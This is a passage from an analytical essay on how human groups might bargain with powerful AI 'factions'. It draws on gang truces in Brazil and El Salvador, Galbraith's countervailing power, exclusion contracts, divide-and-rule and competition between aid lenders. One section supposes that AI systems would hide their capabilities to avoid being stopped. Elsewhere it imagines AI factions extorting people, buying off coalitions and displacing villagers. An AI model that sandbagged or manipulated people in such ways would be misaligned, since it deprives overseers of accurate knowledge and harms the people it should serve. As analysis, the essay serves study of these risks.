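The study has weaknesses that the Salvadoran one doesn't have. The PCC chose which favelas to enter first, and people may hesitate to report crimes to the police once a gang runs their neighborhood. Biderman and colleagues found no general drop in crime reporting in favelas, but they couldn't check the favelas with a PCC presence separately.

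Investigators told the researchers that the PCC used its monopoly to sell buyers lower-quality drugs instead of raising the price. Police once seized more than a kilogram of supposed cocaine that contained too little of the drug to prove a crime. The PCC left street dealing to separate sellers, each of whom had to buy a fixed amount from it. It therefore did not need to send out armed tax collectors, which may have made its monopoly more peaceful than others.

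A dominant gang can also use its strength against outsiders. In May 2006, the PCC launched coordinated attacks on the police and other security forces, apparently because the state had decided to move some of the gang's leaders to a maximum-security prison. The attacks and the police retaliation killed more than 150 people.

### From gangs to AI factions

The Salvadoran case suggests that a deal between AI factions could make people both safer and poorer, even if the factions had never competed for their business. A faction that no longer had to guard a border could use its drones to inspect barns and find hidden income. As with the drug prices, the cost might spread to people who never dealt directly with either faction.

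However, rivalry might restrain AI factions less than it restrained the gangs. Rival gangs extorted less because they needed the same scarce people to fight and to collect. Two AI factions short of computing power could face a similar choice between fighting and extorting, but a faction that could easily run more copies of itself might do both at the same time.

The gangs also depended on their victims because they produced very little themselves. The delivery company noted that they generally preferred steady payments to violence that would keep trucks away. They faced a state as well, and some evidence suggests that extra policing modestly reduced what they charged. AI factions might have no government to fear and, once they no longer needed human labor, little use for people's payments.

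The fall in killings is the part of the Salvadoran result least safe to apply to AI. Many of the murders came from fights over which gang would collect from a neighborhood, so they stopped when the gangs agreed on borders. If two factions wanted villagers' land rather than their money, agreeing on a border would only decide which faction drove the villagers off it.

Peace between AI factions could be worth far more than peace between gangs, though, as long as the factions still needed people. The gangs' pact reduced the yearly risk of death by about 1 in 2,000. If a war between factions would kill 1 person in 50, avoiding it would reduce the risk by 40 times as much, and people might reasonably accept much heavier extortion in return.

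## Organized human groups bargaining with AI systems

In most of the examples so far, each person faced the factions alone. People can also organize and bargain as one party, as steelworkers do when they form a union. Countervailing power is the bargaining strength that one side of a market gains by organizing when the other side is concentrated.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term "countervailing power" in *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists had usually expected competitors to restrain a powerful firm, since a mill that overcharged would lose customers to another mill. In his chapter on the term (reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, 2001), Galbraith argued that a few large firms had stopped competing on price in many industries, and that strong buyers and unions now restrained them instead.

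The clearest example is labor. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers still worked 72 hours a week because they couldn't easily move away or go without a job. Galbraith argues that the steel companies' power led to the steelworkers' union. It gave workers a reason to organize, and a union could win them a share of the companies' monopoly profits. Unions were also strong in other concentrated industries, such as cars and rubber. They were almost absent from farming, where employers had little power over wages. But farm workers kept trying to organize in California, where large farmers had more power over wages.

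A union can claim a share of a company's profits only if the company loses money when the union's members stop working. An AI faction that no longer needed human labor could be immensely rich and lose nothing from a strike, so powerful AI factions would not necessarily provoke strong human organizations.

Many economists disliked Galbraith's theory. George Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful parties may divide a monopoly's profits between them. For example, a supermarket chain that gets lower prices from food producers doesn't have to charge its shoppers less. Galbraith later admitted that he had taken the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

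Later bargaining theory kept part of the idea of countervailing power. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) explains that size can help a buyer by changing what happens if talks fail. A large buyer can more credibly threaten to make the product itself, and a seller that loses a large order may struggle to find other customers for it. It remains unclear whether the buyer's own customers benefit, and in some models they pay more.

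The American Antitrust Institute (2008), a research and advocacy group, therefore distinguishes countervailing power, which can help or harm consumers, from monopsony, which generally harms them. In a later paper for the institute, Alexander (2020) urges lawmakers and courts not to treat countervailing power as a remedy for concentration. People between AI factions could have the same problem, because power plant operators who organized to get a better price from the factions could also charge the hospital more.

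### Three groups with the same thing to sell

Suppose a faction needs repairs worth 100 to it, and any of three human groups can do all the work. A group that doesn't get the job earns nothing, so each group's disagreement point is zero. If one group asks for 40, another can ask for 30, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero. If the groups bargain as one and have the same bargaining power as the faction, they get 50, or about 16.7 each.

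Mohseni proves a general version of this result. Each group names the payment it requires, and the AI hires the cheapest. When the groups are identical, each ends up with only its disagreement point, no matter how much the AI depends on the work. If their disagreement points are 0, 10 and 30, the first group can get at most 10, because the second would undercut any higher demand.

Leverage therefore requires a bottleneck, something the AI needs and can get from only one seller. A faction with a low θ depends on people, but not necessarily on any particular people. The three repair groups can create a bottleneck by combining. They would also be safe from undercutting if the faction had enough work for four groups, because it would want to hire all three anyway.

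### Who holds the bottlenecks

Advanced chips are probably the clearest bottleneck today. A few companies make them, and the Dutch company ASML has for years been the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Electricity suppliers are easier to replace because many plants can generate power, although the owner of the only power line to a data center has a strong bargaining position. Governments have leverage through permits and export controls, but a country that refuses a permit may lose the data center to a neighbor that grants one. Most workers are more like the three repair groups.

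Whoever controls a bottleneck may not use it for everyone's benefit. In Mohseni's example, an elite making up 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI gives human welfare no weight (α = 0), the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence, θ, reaches about 0.92. Everyone else stays better off only if α is at least 0.81 even when θ is only 0.5, and at least 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

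This gap depends on the assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and loses more if talks fail. If everyone else matched the elite on both, they would not need the AI to care about them at θ = 0.5.

Chip company shareholders have little reason to share their gains with people they don't need. Governments may have more reason, since they usually depend on their citizens for taxes. But Mohseni cites research showing that states tend to be less accountable when they depend little on taxes from their citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from an AI faction could become less accountable in the same way. Alaska offers some hope because it has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, though Alaskans can vote out politicians who cut it.

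### Threatening to stop the next system

Chip makers, or a government that controls them, could also refuse to supply chips for a more capable AI system. Suppose people get 60 a month under the current system and would get only 40 under its successor, while the AI's own output would rise from 100 to 1,000. People would do better to block the successor. Both sides would prefer a deal that allows the successor and gives people 70, but the AI would be much stronger by the time it had to keep its promise.

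Mohseni therefore recommends setting up ways to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still stop the transition. If people wait, they will have to negotiate those terms from a weaker position.

The threat also gives AI systems a reason to hide what they can do. If people would stop any system they knew to be highly capable, even a system that cared about them might do better by appearing weaker. In Mohseni's model, this happens when hiding takes little effort and inspectors are unlikely to notice. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to stop a system on capability alone, because inspections might then reveal very little.

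### Buying off one member

If the three repair groups bargain as one seller, a faction has to pay them 50. But it could privately offer one group 17 to do the work alone, slightly more than that group's 16.7 share. If the group accepts, the faction saves 33 and the other two groups get nothing. A group that fears another will accept first might settle for much less than 17.

Even smaller offers can break up larger coalitions. If 100 groups shared the 50 equally, each would get 0.5, and the faction could win one over by offering 0.51. The total it must offer also depends on how many groups it needs.

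| Groups the faction needs | Cost of offering each one 17 | Saving compared with paying the coalition 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17 | 33 |
| Two | 34 | 16 |
| All three | 51 | None |

A coalition is therefore safest when the faction needs every group in it. The groups could also agree to fine any member that makes a separate deal. With a fine of 34, the faction would have to offer a group more than 50 to make such a deal, so it would do better to pay the coalition. But someone has to collect the fine, and the faction may protect the group that owes it.

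A faction can use similar tactics to keep a rival out. Suppose A supplies electricity to three villages, Ash, Birch and Cedar. B will build a competing power line only if at least two of them are free to buy from it. Competition would save each village 10 a month and cost A 24 a month. A can pay Ash and Birch slightly more than 10 a month each not to buy from B. A then spends just over 20 a month to keep 24, and Cedar gets neither cheaper electricity nor a payment.

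A might not have to pay that much. *Naked Exclusion*, by Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), points out that buyers may sign such contracts for almost nothing if each expects the others to sign. Segal and Whinston's 2000 comment on that paper shows that a seller can also succeed by approaching buyers one at a time. If Ash refuses, A can still profitably pay Birch and Cedar, so refusing won't bring B in. Ash might as well sign for a tiny payment. A then needs only one more village, and Birch knows that A can pay Cedar instead, so Birch also signs for very little.

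### Divide and rule

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, explain how rulers who rob everyone can stay in power. Suppose farmers and miners each produce 100 a year, and the ruler takes 40 from each group. Together the two groups could remove him and keep everything. But if the farmers propose this, the ruler can seize all the farmers' output, stop taxing the miners and pay them 10. The miners then have 110 if they stay loyal and 100 if they rebel. The farmers expect this and keep quiet, so the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

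Money from sources such as oil or foreign aid makes it easier for a ruler to buy off opponents. An AI faction with its own factories would also have plenty to spend on buying off opponents.

AI could make these tactics easier. A human ruler has to guess what each group would accept, but an AI faction that talked to the members every day might learn that one group was in debt and would take 5. It could make private offers to everyone at once and monitor whether those who accepted kept their side of the deal. It might also persuade each group that the others had already signed. The models El and Zou trained to persuade improved only modestly, so this concern applies more to future systems than to current ones.

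Organizers could also use AI to count pledges or detect secret deals. A union would take a serious risk by relying on an AI adviser supplied by the faction it was bargaining with.

### Playing rivals off against each other

People can also gain leverage without organizing, by threatening to turn to a rival faction, as long as there are at least two bidders. African governments that borrowed from both China and the World Bank give some idea of how well this works.

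The World Bank attaches conditions to some of its loans, such as selling state companies or opening government accounts to the public. In African countries, the average number of conditions per project rose from 6.5 in 1980 to 36.5 in 1988, then fell to 7.6 in 2013. China usually lends without demanding policy reforms. Just before Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund planned to help the country rebuild if its government freed up markets and made its finances more transparent. Angola instead took a $2 billion loan from China, backed by oil.

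Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested whether the World Bank eased its terms in response to Chinese aid. Using data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, the study reports 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. The effect is probably much smaller than that wording implies. An earlier version of the paper (Hernandez, 2015) estimates 16% fewer conditions when the logarithm of Chinese aid rises by one, that is, when aid becomes about 2.7 times as large. For a country facing 20 conditions, that would remove about three.

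The estimate has several other weaknesses:

- The figures for Chinese aid come from media reports and cover only 2000 to 2012.
- In the analysis of China alone, the effect was no longer statistically significant when Hernandez kept only the significant control variables. It was more stable in the analysis that included other new donors.
- Kuwaiti aid had the opposite effect in that analysis, and a country that received average amounts from both donors got no clear reduction.
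- The effect of Chinese aid appeared only in low-income countries, although Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to have more bargaining power.
- The study counts conditions but can't measure how demanding each one is.

In *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean studied 807 World Bank projects from 2004 to 2017 and found that borrowers with closer ties to China accepted fewer conditions. McLean argues that a threat to switch lenders works only if it is believable. Pakistan, which voted much as China did at the United Nations and had 280 Chinese-funded projects, could make that threat more easily than Argentina, which had 67 projects and more distant relations with China. The evidence is mixed, since McLean also cites a study that found Chinese aid had no effect on the number of conditions.

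Even where the strategy worked, ordinary people may not have benefited. The conditions that countries friendly with China avoided included reforms to make governments more transparent and accountable. A government that avoids such conditions gets a better deal for itself, but its citizens may find it harder to find out where the money went.

### When the rivals settle

This leverage can disappear quickly. Mkandawire (2010) writes that the end of the Cold War ruled out playing donors off against each other in Africa. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning, 2004) finds that Western conditions on aid became more effective once the Soviet Union was gone. But *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) reports that undemocratic governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist political change.

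Donors can also stop competing while all of them remain active. In Hernandez's data, aid from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates was associated with fewer World Bank conditions in middle-income countries, but not after 2000. Hernandez suggests that these donors may have begun coordinating with the Bank. After 2000, French and British aid was associated with more conditions, perhaps for the same reason.

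People who expect two AI factions to settle should therefore ask for payment in things that last. A village that gets solar panels while the factions are bidding for its help can keep using them after a settlement, but the factions may then have no reason to keep a promise of cheap electricity.

### When each strategy is worth its cost

Organizing helps human groups most when a faction can easily replace one group with another, while playing factions off against each other helps most when the factions want more work than people can supply. Suppose there are three groups, and each job a group can do is worth 100 to either faction. If the factions have only two jobs between them, one group is left without work. If each faction has two jobs, there are four jobs for three groups.

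| | Each group's average pay from rival factions | Each group's average pay from a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Two jobs, groups bargain separately | 0 | 0 |
| Two jobs, groups sell as one | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Four jobs, groups bargain separately | 100 | 50 |
| Four jobs, groups sell as one | 100 | 50 |

With two jobs, groups that bargain separately don't benefit from rivalry between the factions, because they still undercut each other. If they organize, they get half the value of the two jobs, or 100 in total. With four jobs, rival factions bid pay up to 100 even without a union. A cartel pays only 50, and organizing doesn't raise that because the cartel already needs every group.

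The table assumes that an organized group can always get half the value of its work, which may be too optimistic when the group faces a cartel. Snyder describes studies of drug and hospital markets in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. A large union facing a single AI buyer might likewise gain little from its size.

Organizing might also help humans break a cartel of factions. Snyder explains that colluding sellers may have to charge a large buyer less because each is tempted to undercut the others to win the large order. A union could create a similar temptation by selling a year's work in one contract. Two factions would then keep their agreement only if they valued next month's gains at about 94% or more of this month's, compared with 50% when they hire by the month.

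Playing factions off against each other can be dangerous. With four jobs, a group gains 50 a month by making rivals bid instead of accepting what a cartel would pay. If the losing faction might retaliate with an attack that would cost the group 500, the strategy is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below 10% a month. Success also gives the factions a stronger reason to settle with each other, since in this example a cartel would save them 150 a month.

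Both strategies lose value as machines improve. In the original repair example, suppose machines can do the work for 10, so hiring people saves the faction only 10. The three groups together then get 5, or about 1.7 each, and the faction can break their coalition by offering one of them 2. If running the union costs each group 3 a month, each would be better off without it.
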